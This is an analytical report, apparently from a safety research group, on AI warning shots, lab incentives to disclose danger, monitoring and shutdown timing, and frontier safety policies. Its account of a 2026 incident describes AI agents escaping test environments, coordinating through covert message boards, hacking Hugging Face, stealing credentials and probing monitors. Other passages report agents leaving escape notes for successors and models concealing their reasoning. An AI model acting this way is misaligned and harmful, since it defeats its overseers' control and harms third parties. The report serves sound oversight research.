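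Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that an AI that could defeat humanity would not make clumsy mistakes, so any warning shot would almost certainly come from a much weaker one. People could draw the wrong lesson from it. For instance, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. In *The Lemoine Effect*, they add that AI systems have already deceived people and tried to escape in small, unimpressive ways, and that researchers have become used to it as a result.

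They also doubt that a shock leads to a sensible response. Whether or not COVID-19 came from a laboratory, it gave governments good reason to stop experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but such work was continuing largely unrestricted in August 2025. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. People who have a plan ready can use a shock to carry it out, even if the plan doesn't address what happened.

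The events of 2026 partly support both sides. The Hugging Face hack was a visible failure, as the optimists expected, but within about a week of OpenAI's announcement, commentators disagreed about what it meant. Soares called it a warning "to not make them smarter", as Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) report in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treated it mainly as a warning about attacks on hospitals, banks and utilities. The legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, thought the real lesson was that self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes.

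Still, the response went beyond the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares saw in 2025. Madison Mills (2026) reports in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that the hack and the incidents that followed led top AI executives to call for a slowdown, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September.

### What a warning shot has to do

Researchers at MIRI have since turned this scepticism into a framework. For a warning shot to lead to an effective response, they think it has to meet these conditions:

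1. It is likely to happen.
2. It happens early enough for people to prevent the larger catastrophe.
3. It is visceral, so that people notice it and remember it.
4. It is sudden. If the harm builds up slowly, people get used to it.
5. It goes well beyond what observers expected, since an event they had fully predicted would not change their minds.
6. People attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was really essential.
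7. It turns people against further AI development, and doesn't make them want more of it.

An eighth condition is that someone well placed has a workable policy ready. The researchers leave it out of their assessments because it depends little on the event itself. They apply the other seven to events that people often suggest as possible warning shots.

| Possible event | In its favour | Where it may fail |
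|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI's help | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI; may leave governments too busy to regulate; creates demand for medical AI |
| AI in military command | Already happening | Secret and gradual; armed forces want more of it |
| Armed robots used against people | Shocking to watch | Earlier steps caused little lasting reaction; people may blame the police or the manufacturer; robots spare soldiers' lives |
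| Much better software for military drones | Could come early and be dramatic | May look like ordinary military progress; encourages investment |
| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Likely, disruptive and probably involves AI | People already expect such attacks; companies offer AI as the defence |

The pandemic would be the most shocking of these, but people might never learn that AI was involved. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from. To show that AI had helped, investigators would probably need an AI company's records of the attacker's conversations. The company might have deleted those records or might prefer to hide them, and a careful attacker would have spread the work over several accounts and models.

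For cyberattacks, the researchers compare two cases from before AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 a ransom attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused no physical damage but led to panic buying, queues at petrol stations and White House involvement. The researchers infer that disruption to daily life matters more than technical sophistication. They conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response.

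This checklist is useful, but almost any list this long makes success look unlikely. If an event has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the seven conditions, it has only a 21% chance of meeting them all. With five such events, the chance that at least one meets them all rises to 69%. Neither calculation is reliable, because the probabilities aren't independent. A disaster that kills millions would meet several conditions at once, making success more likely. An event that fails to get a response also makes people more used to the next one, which lowers the next one's chance of success.

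The seventh condition also assumes MIRI's own goal of stopping development. Someone who thinks the right response to a cyberattack is better cyberdefence would see some of the outcomes MIRI calls failures as successes. A single dramatic moment may also not be necessary. OpenAI announced its September pause after two months of separate disclosures, and the MIRI researchers acknowledge that effective governance might come in many steps.

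### Why a true warning can look like manipulation

If a developer finds evidence of danger in its own laboratory, telling the others might not work. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines why by modeling two competing labs. Each lab has an early warning system whose readings the other cannot see, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to its rival.

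The first result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its current state after conditions have changed. A lab that pauses to work on safety may lose its place in the race, so both labs wait for too high a level of risk before acting. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce coordinated action.

The second result is that labs distrust each other's warnings. A lab gains if its rival slows down, so it has a reason to disclose only the most alarming evidence. The rival knows this and discounts what it hears, including true warnings.

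A rival's warning can lose much of its value as evidence if the rival might exaggerate. To illustrate with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious danger, and its rival would certainly warn it if the danger were real. If the rival never exaggerates, a warning raises the probability to 100%. If the rival would also give the warning half the time when there was no danger, the probability rises only to 18%. Suppose the lab can then run its own test, which detects a real danger 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. A positive result raises the probability from 18% to 64%.

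The paper similarly finds that warnings are most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. A lab far ahead of the others would see the danger first, but its rivals would then be least able to check its evidence. By the time they could, they might be close to building the same system. An outside evaluator whom both labs trusted could help, though the paper's model includes only the two labs.

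A warning can backfire even when the rival can check the evidence. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Haotian Ding, 2026) models a warning that the rival fully believes. Because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, the warning also suggests that the sender is ahead, and the rival may speed up to close the gap. An advanced lab has more to lose from this, so it keeps quiet more often.

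Suppose that 60% of dangerous findings come from advanced labs, that a rival speeds up if it thinks the lab issuing a warning is more likely than not to be advanced, and that being chased harms an advanced lab twice as much as a less advanced one. With suitable values for the other parameters in Ding's model, advanced labs report 20% of their dangerous findings, the others report 30%, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. If the reward for reporting rises by a quarter, those reporting rates rise to 25% and 37.5%, but the rival speeds up after 62.5% of warnings. However, the model also shows that if a lab's only reward for warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall, even after the rival's reaction.

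Ding gives a real example of the suspicion. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access while defenders fixed them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so Altman had his own reasons for saying this, and an outsider could not easily tell which company's claims to discount.

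Even a warning that everyone believes may have little effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI and predicts that a limited disaster would change little if the winner still took nearly everything. In that model, such a disaster matters only if it leads regulators to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm.

### Why outsiders start late

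Companies use their strongest models internally before they release them, so everyone else's warning period starts later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of an AI race, assumes that others can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag.

Delays in releasing models matter most when progress is fastest. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, AI is halfway through the capability range after about 15 months. If a company takes three months to release the halfway model, the public first sees it at about the time takeoff ends. The same delay at the start would leave the public behind by much less, because AI takes 11 months to cover the first quarter of the range.

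Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and that the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back.

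The sources are anonymous, and people who are worried may be more willing to talk to a reporter, but neither objection contradicts the claim that the internal models are much stronger. Staff at both companies are also debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models. That would keep the models away from criminals, but it would also remove the public release, which is when outsiders' warning time starts. Outsiders would then depend on leaks, legal duties to report incidents, and inspections like METR's, from which Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

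Insiders also had signs of trouble before the Hugging Face hack. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* quotes an OpenAI employee who said the hack felt like a big warning shot from outside but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes a letter of 3 August in which state attorneys general cited reports of earlier red flags inside the company. In one case, an agent had written notes telling its successors how to break out of the company's systems. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. According to Glyn Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), the company seems to have known about this for months before it told anyone.

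Publication doesn't guarantee that the public will notice, either. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* points out that when every month brings a large advance, casual readers of the news see only steady progress.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

Insiders, by contrast, have too much evidence. In September Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had bypassed guardrails, escaped from test environments, hijacked websites and tried to get around monitors. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real harm, some were unsuccessful attempts, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour.

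The total is less alarming given that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. In one experiment, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could not complete the task without escaping its test environment, it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts. But a serious incident could easily go unnoticed among so many mostly harmless ones.

Suppose a company records every incident as it happens and has 30,000 to review, ten of which point to a grave danger. If each review takes 20 minutes, a team of 20 people working 40 hours a week needs twelve and a half weeks to review them all, and new incidents arrive in the meantime. A serious case waits about six weeks on average, the same detection lag as in the worked case, even though the company recorded it immediately.

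An automatic filter could greatly shorten the wait. If it flags nine of the ten serious cases and 1% of the harmless ones, the team has only 309 cases to read and can finish in a day. But about 97% of those are false alarms, so reviewers may come to expect the next one to be harmless too. The filter also misses one serious case, which may well be the strangest, because people design filters to catch the kinds of misbehaviour they have already thought of. AI executives told Mills that models often get past guardrails with techniques that may never have occurred to a human.

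Better records may not fix this, because a model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Ritika Verma (2026) argues that companies moved quickly to lock down their test environments after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

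## How fast must a developer stop a model that misbehaves?

A developer that doesn't fully trust a model can still use it while monitoring it closely. Software records what the model does, a second AI system searches the record for signs of trouble, and staff stop the model if something looks wrong. This plan can work even if nobody understands why the model misbehaves. But staff have to stop the model before it does serious harm, and AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) work fast.

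### Checking before and reviewing after

A monitor can check a model's actions before they take effect or review them afterwards. Checking first makes the model wait for clearance, but it needs no warning time, because the monitor blocks any harmful action it recognises. If the monitor reviews actions afterwards, the model keeps working in the meantime. The developer can then prevent the harm only if the review, the decision and the shutdown together take less time than the harm takes to occur.

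Checking actions before allowing them slows the work. OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. A person who spent one minute approving each action would need about 293 hours, more than seven working weeks, to approve what the agents did in about five days. If only one action in a hundred needed a person's approval, the approvals would take about three hours. An AI monitor is much quicker than a person, but it uses computing power and makes mistakes.

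A developer can therefore check the riskiest actions before they run and review the rest later. For example, in one mode of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, when the agent requests special permissions, a second model reviews the request and either blocks it or asks the user. It makes sense to check an action beforehand if people couldn't undo it in time, such as publishing a password, and to review it later if they could, such as deleting a file that has a backup.

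Checking actions before the model takes them protects only against harm that the monitor detects. If the monitor wrongly approves an action, the developer has to rely on a later review.

### A safety case for a coding agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) develop one for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. The danger is that the agent might be scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) and plant harmful code.

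One claim in the safety case is that if RobotCorp confirms scheming, it will suspend the agent and withdraw everything the agent has written since the last verified version of the code. Barrett and colleagues raise three objections about timing.

The first is that detection and take-down take time, so the harmful code could reach a robot before they are complete. Their answer is to keep code out of the product until it has passed automated checks, and to have two people also review any change that affects safety. A slow review then delays the product but doesn't expose anyone to harmful code.

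Some problems will come to light only later, for example when RobotCorp looks at months of the agent's changes together and finds that several harmless-looking pieces combine into something dangerous. RobotCorp would then trace all the agent's recent work, pull it from every build and hold it until someone had checked it again. This response does depend on warning time, because it works only if the company finds the problem before a robot hurts someone.

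The second objection is that the agent might become more capable during the three months the safety case is valid. RobotCorp answers that whenever it introduces a new version of the model or changes the agent's permissions, the agent can only propose code changes until the company has repeated its tests.

The third objection is harder to answer, because suspending the agent does nothing about code in robots that customers have already bought. Barrett and colleagues accept that take-down isn't enough here, so they rely instead on physical limits that the software cannot override, and on auditing the affected robots and recalling them if necessary.

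They don't say how long taking down a model would take. They propose to find out by triggering a real alarm and timing the response, but they note that this evidence has yet to be gathered. OpenAI's response to a real incident in 2026 provides some timings.

### The signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI trains and tests its models in closed environments that are supposed to keep them off the open internet. One test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the main events before and during the hack, often to the minute.

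On 12 May an agent left a message on a shared internal server, asking other agents for a file it needed. More messages followed, and the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

A month later, on 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use knocked the server out. The next day, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and just after midnight (all times are UTC) the agents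 were on the internet again.

The table below shows how much time was left at each point before 04:38 on 11 July, when the agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's production systems.

| Date | Event | Response | Time left before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First message between agents | None known | 59 days |
| About 26 May | A team sees the message board in use and forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still unaware of its significance in early July | 45 days |
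| 27 June | Security alert | On-call staff let the test continue | 2 weeks |
| 5 July | Responders find the server compromised | OpenAI takes it offline and replaces it | 5 days |
| 7 July | Replacement server in use | OpenAI resumes the tests | About 4 days |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None until 19 July | 3 days |

(The replacement server came online early on 6 July according to the technical report. A timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day as the report, lists it under 8 July.)

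OpenAI had forty-five days of warning, which is enough for almost any monitoring plan, but the team that noticed the behaviour in May was apparently not the team that could act on it. The detection lag therefore continued until at least 27 June, a month later.

The decision on 27 June doesn't seem to have been slow. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, notes that on-call staff already knew the agents were using the message board to move through the network. They had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. On 5 July responders did act, but treated the problem mainly as a flaw in the server. They repaired the flaw and let the tests resume without understanding the wider problem with the agents, which soon found another flaw.

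OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that they "should have".

### From the breach to the shutdown

Hugging Face dates the attack to 9–13 July. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. The worst of the attack happened over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so it probably took about two days to notice. The company knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but did not know whose system it was. It also announced that serious alerts would now reach a responder within minutes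 on any day of the week.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

At 12:03 on 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised another alert. By then the agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, and nobody had yet connected this with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

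On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, compared evidence and concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably the attackers. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

Turning the models off took longer still. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that staff had since found running. A large developer may have many copies and versions of a model running in different places, and it has to find them all before it can stop them.

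### OpenAI's 30-minute targets

In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it improved its safeguards, then published new response times in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Simple detectors continuously examine a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which look at the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this system surfaces concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

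| Interval | How long it took | New target |
|---|---|---|
| From the first alert (27 June) to taking the server offline (5 July) | 8 days | 30 minutes |
| From the agents' return to the internet (8 July) to the next alert (19 July) | 11.5 days | 30 minutes, but only from when a monitor surfaces the activity |
| From the first theft of Hugging Face secrets to that alert | 8.3 days | The same |
| From that alert to the start of the shutdown | 5 hours 34 minutes | 30 minutes |
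| From Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's recognition of its role | About 4 days | None |
| From the start of the shutdown to the last known version being off | About 10 days | None |

The new targets add up to an hour, but the full response takes longer because it also includes the time before a monitor flags the activity and the time needed to carry out the pause. OpenAI has set no target for either. It is building tools to find and halt tests across the whole company, and a system that would end a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

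If staff had met the 30-minute limit on 19 July, they would have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

On 27 June, the new default of pausing the run would probably have mattered more than the time limit. On-call staff had looked into the alert and seen no need to stop the run. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false, and they knew that the activity was real. But the rule still relies on their judgement. ExploitGym asks models to hack things, so a tired responder might reasonably call an alert about hacking a false alarm.

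The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. It covers all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, use tools. For the more capable Astra models, it covers all use with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers and did not say what share of its computing it monitors. If the share were half, the monitoring would use 10% as much computing power as OpenAI uses to run models. That is a lot of money for a company in a race, and a rival that skipped the monitoring could spend it on building a stronger model.

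### Harm that takes minutes

An hour can be far too long to take to stop a misbehaving model. At 04:35 on 11 July, an agent took the step that opened the breach at Hugging Face. Three minutes later it had secrets from the production systems, and by 05:04 the agents had posted stolen credentials on their message board for others to use. If a monitor had first flagged the activity at 04:35 and OpenAI had taken its full hour to respond, it would have paused the agents at 05:35, half an hour after they shared the credentials. Agents also set one another short deadlines. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes to do so.

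OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. Even if staff had taken the full 30 minutes to decide, they would have had over 23 hours to spare. This is plausible, because the agents had spent days breaking rules in ways a monitor could detect. But the margin comes almost entirely from those days, and OpenAI can't count on as much warning next time.

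Some evidence suggests that warning time can shrink. In May, two weeks passed between the first message and the first confirmed use of the internal server to reach the internet. When OpenAI resumed its tests in July on a repaired server, the agents got back onto the internet within about a day and had a new message board running 16 hours later. OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the old message board was in use. The two cases aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and the server's flaws differed. Still, a developer that interrupts misbehaviour without correcting it may get less warning the second time.

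If a model could cause harm within minutes, the developer needs to check its actions before they take effect or let software stop it without waiting for a person. Each false alarm would then interrupt work that may be expensive to restart, so automatic shutdown seems reasonable only for actions that nobody can undo.

### Harm that builds for weeks

Harm can also build up so slowly that no single event seems to justify an alert. The agents' first message board lasted 54 days, from 12 May to 5 July, and OpenAI cleared it only as a side effect of replacing the server. One message asking for a missing file looks merely odd, and only someone who saw many messages from separate runs would realise that the agents were working together. A 30-minute limit doesn't help here, because it starts only after a monitor has flagged something.

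OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the hack. During the run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Counting incidents alone would not have revealed this rise. The agents also became more likely to probe off-limits parts of their environment, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it.

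Spreading harm over many small steps doesn't always make it harder to catch. If each of 50 steps has an independent 2% chance of raising an alert, the chance that at least one does is 64%. But the chances often aren't independent. If the monitor misses the first step because it looks harmless, it will probably miss the other 49 for the same reason.

Barrett and colleagues address this by having RobotCorp analyse each change and the agent's whole history of changes. They propose to test the method by hiding harmful code across two to five changes and counting how many further changes pass before the company notices. They acknowledge that this kind of check has no standard precedent. A developer could similarly have people review trends across runs every week. A weekly review is slow compared with 30 minutes, but it could have caught the message board well before the breach.

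Slow problems are even harder to find if the model hides them. OpenAI's monitoring depends partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including work at Anthropic, has found this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told Fortune that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make concealment less likely. The agents in the Hugging Face incident often wrote openly about what they were doing, so the incident doesn't show how well the monitoring works when a model conceals its plans.

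### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI replies that the agents were running without the safeguards it gives customers, and that these would have detected the incident. It has tested this in several ways since July. The instructions and surrounding software that customers get could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Codex's auto-review mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. The filters that stop customers from using the models for dangerous hacking would also have flagged the work as unsafe.

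The auto-review result is the most relevant to warning time because that mode checks risky actions before they happen. The filters are weaker evidence because they would presumably have flagged honest attempts at ExploitGym too, since it is a hacking test.

Even a 100-fold reduction can leave some break-ins, because a developer runs its models a great many times. If 10% of 10,000 runs would otherwise have led to a break-in, ten still would. One break-in might be enough if the agent shares what it finds, as these agents did. OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary, and it obtained them after it knew what to look for. For its wider review of past runs, it had improved its monitors specifically to spot the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident.

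OpenAI had left the safeguards off to measure the most its models could do. As a result, an unreleased research model that could break into other companies' systems had fewer safeguards than the products OpenAI sells. Some of the safeguards would have spoiled the measurement, but a monitor that blocked only actions aimed outside the test environment would still have let the agents try the hacking tasks they had been set.

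## How much time do commitments triggered by capability tests assume?

Monitoring catches a model after it has begun to misbehave. An if-then commitment should start the response earlier, when a test shows that a model could do serious harm, even if it has never tried to.

Anthropic adopted this kind of commitment in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's original policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards for the next level in place before its models reached it.

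The first policy also committed Anthropic to testing its models every three months and keeping a sixfold buffer in effective compute (training compute, adjusted for improvements in method) between its current models and the threshold. It dropped both figures in October 2024. Anthropic (2026), the web page where it records changes to the policy, admits that its latest tests had been three days late and that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic had found that a three-month deadline pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well, and it thought the science was too immature for anyone to say how large the buffer should be. Under the new rule, it would do a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements.

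Those complaints are reasonable, since a bad test may detect nothing even if it is run on time. But without a buffer of known size, nobody can work out whether the safeguards would be ready in time.

### What the companies promise now

The main current documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI applied its framework in August 2026 and has said it will revise it.

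| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it tests | No interval; a risk report every 3–6 months | Before any deployment that might reach a new threshold, and at chosen points in development | Throughout a model's life |
| Early warning | No buffer; the threshold for automated research also counts if Anthropic expects to cross it | A "High" threshold below the "Critical" one | Early-warning tests, and "tracked" levels below the critical ones |
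| When safeguards are due | No date | Before release at High; during development at Critical | Before a model reaches a critical level |

Anthropic's reporting interval is the only entry measured in months. The others give the order of events but not the time between them, which depends on how fast the models improve.

Anthropic has changed its policy the most. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It now publishes goals for its safeguards in a separate roadmap and describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments.

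Each risk report covers Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but it has no deadline for making that determination. A development just after a report's cut-off date could stay out of public view for about seven months if it didn't prompt such a determination.

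OpenAI ties its tests to launches, so the time between tests is the time between launches, unless it adds a test during development. It also promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, but doesn't say how far in advance that would be. It must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards such a model needs. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy loosened the rules on release. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, but it would now release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The same revision shifted priority from safety drills to continuous attempts by testers to break OpenAI's safeguards. These attempts may improve the safeguards, but drills also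 give managers practice at deciding quickly.

Google DeepMind has moved towards earlier warnings. In the first version of its framework, it said that if a model set off an early-warning test before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. In April 2026 it added the tracked levels. These trigger a proportionate assessment and response when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary on a newsletter about AI risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the company's strongest model against both kinds of level. Google had already withheld that model from the general public, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September.

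### The condition behind the promise

Suppose a developer's alarm goes off when a model is B months short of the dangerous level, measured at the pace of progress when the developer wrote the policy. The developer tests every T months, so it may learn of the alarm up to T months late. It then needs R months to decide what to do and get the safeguards working. If progress is now s times as fast as before, models gain as much in those T + R months as they used to gain in s × (T + R) months. The safeguards are certain to arrive in time only if

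s × (T + R) ≤ B

If tests run every three months and deciding and acting takes two months, a response can take up to five months. A buffer that lasts six months at the old pace of progress leaves one month to spare. If progress becomes more than 1.2 times as fast, the buffer lasts less than five months and the response may come too late.

| Pace of progress (s) | How long the buffer lasts (months) | Longest test interval if the response takes 2 months | Longest response if tests run every 3 months |
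|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 months | 3 months |
| 1.2 | 5 | 3 months | 2 months |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2 months | 1 month |
| 2 | 3 | 1 month | None |
| 3 | 2 | None | Impossible |

Even 1.3 times the old pace, the low end of METR's range, would be too fast for the original schedule. At twice the old pace, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, the developer has to test at least monthly. At three times the old pace, even continuous testing only just works.

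Anthropic's 2023 policy had a sixfold buffer in effective compute and tests every three months. Its current policy gives a hypothetical example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, or 81-fold if the pace of progress doubles. As a rough estimate, the 2023 buffer would last 9.8 months at the ninefold rate. Subtracting the three months between tests would leave Anthropic 6.8 months to decide and act. At the 81-fold rate, the buffer would last 4.9 months, leaving 1.9.

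Test intervals measured in capability shorten automatically when progress speeds up. A fourfold increase in effective compute takes 7.6 months at the old pace and 3.8 months at double that pace. At either pace, however, this interval takes up more than three quarters of the time provided by a sixfold buffer, leaving 2.2 months for the response at the old pace and 1.1 months at the new one. A developer could leave more time for the response by testing after each doubling instead.

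Stopping development helps much more. If the developer makes no further progress after the alarm, R drops out of the condition, leaving s × T ≤ B, and the buffer has to cover only the wait for the next test. The developer in the example could cope with progress at twice the old speed, however long the safeguards took. This is why the promise to pause mattered so much in the original policies. A company that keeps training while it builds its safeguards needs either a large buffer or a very quick response, and needs to know which of the two it has.

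### Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its own rules to a dangerous model, Astra, which it had not yet released and which had no part in the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI rates a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

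| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as High for cybersecurity |
| After the Hugging Face hack | OpenAI halts some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 6 August | It concludes overnight that it can't rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 7 August | It announces this and pauses internal work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
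| 18 August | Its largest planned training run is still on hold, along with many other Astra projects |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It rates Astra as Critical, judges the safeguards sufficient and promises a release "soon" |

OpenAI did release Astra, and by November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was measuring a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI made the decision within days of the tests that raised the alarm, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also told the US government that it would delay the release, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI acted before it had firm evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes some of the evidence that came later. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI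 worried that the model might have seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had known about.

The safeguards took longer. OpenAI restarted the large run three weeks after the alarm and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

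### Did OpenAI have a buffer?

On paper, OpenAI had a buffer of about six months, since it released its first High model in February and could no longer rule out Critical in early August. It used some of that time well, and it can't have made all of its improvements in three weeks. It strengthened its protections against criminal users with each launch, and it credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects. In tests of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a hard hacking task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

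OpenAI was much less ready to contain such a model inside its own research systems, which is what distinguishes Critical from High. It acknowledged on 18 August that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools. A significant number of Astra projects were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure environments. In the 2025 framework, the company had said it expected to update the rules before any of its models became Critical, but it had not written the update when the warning came.

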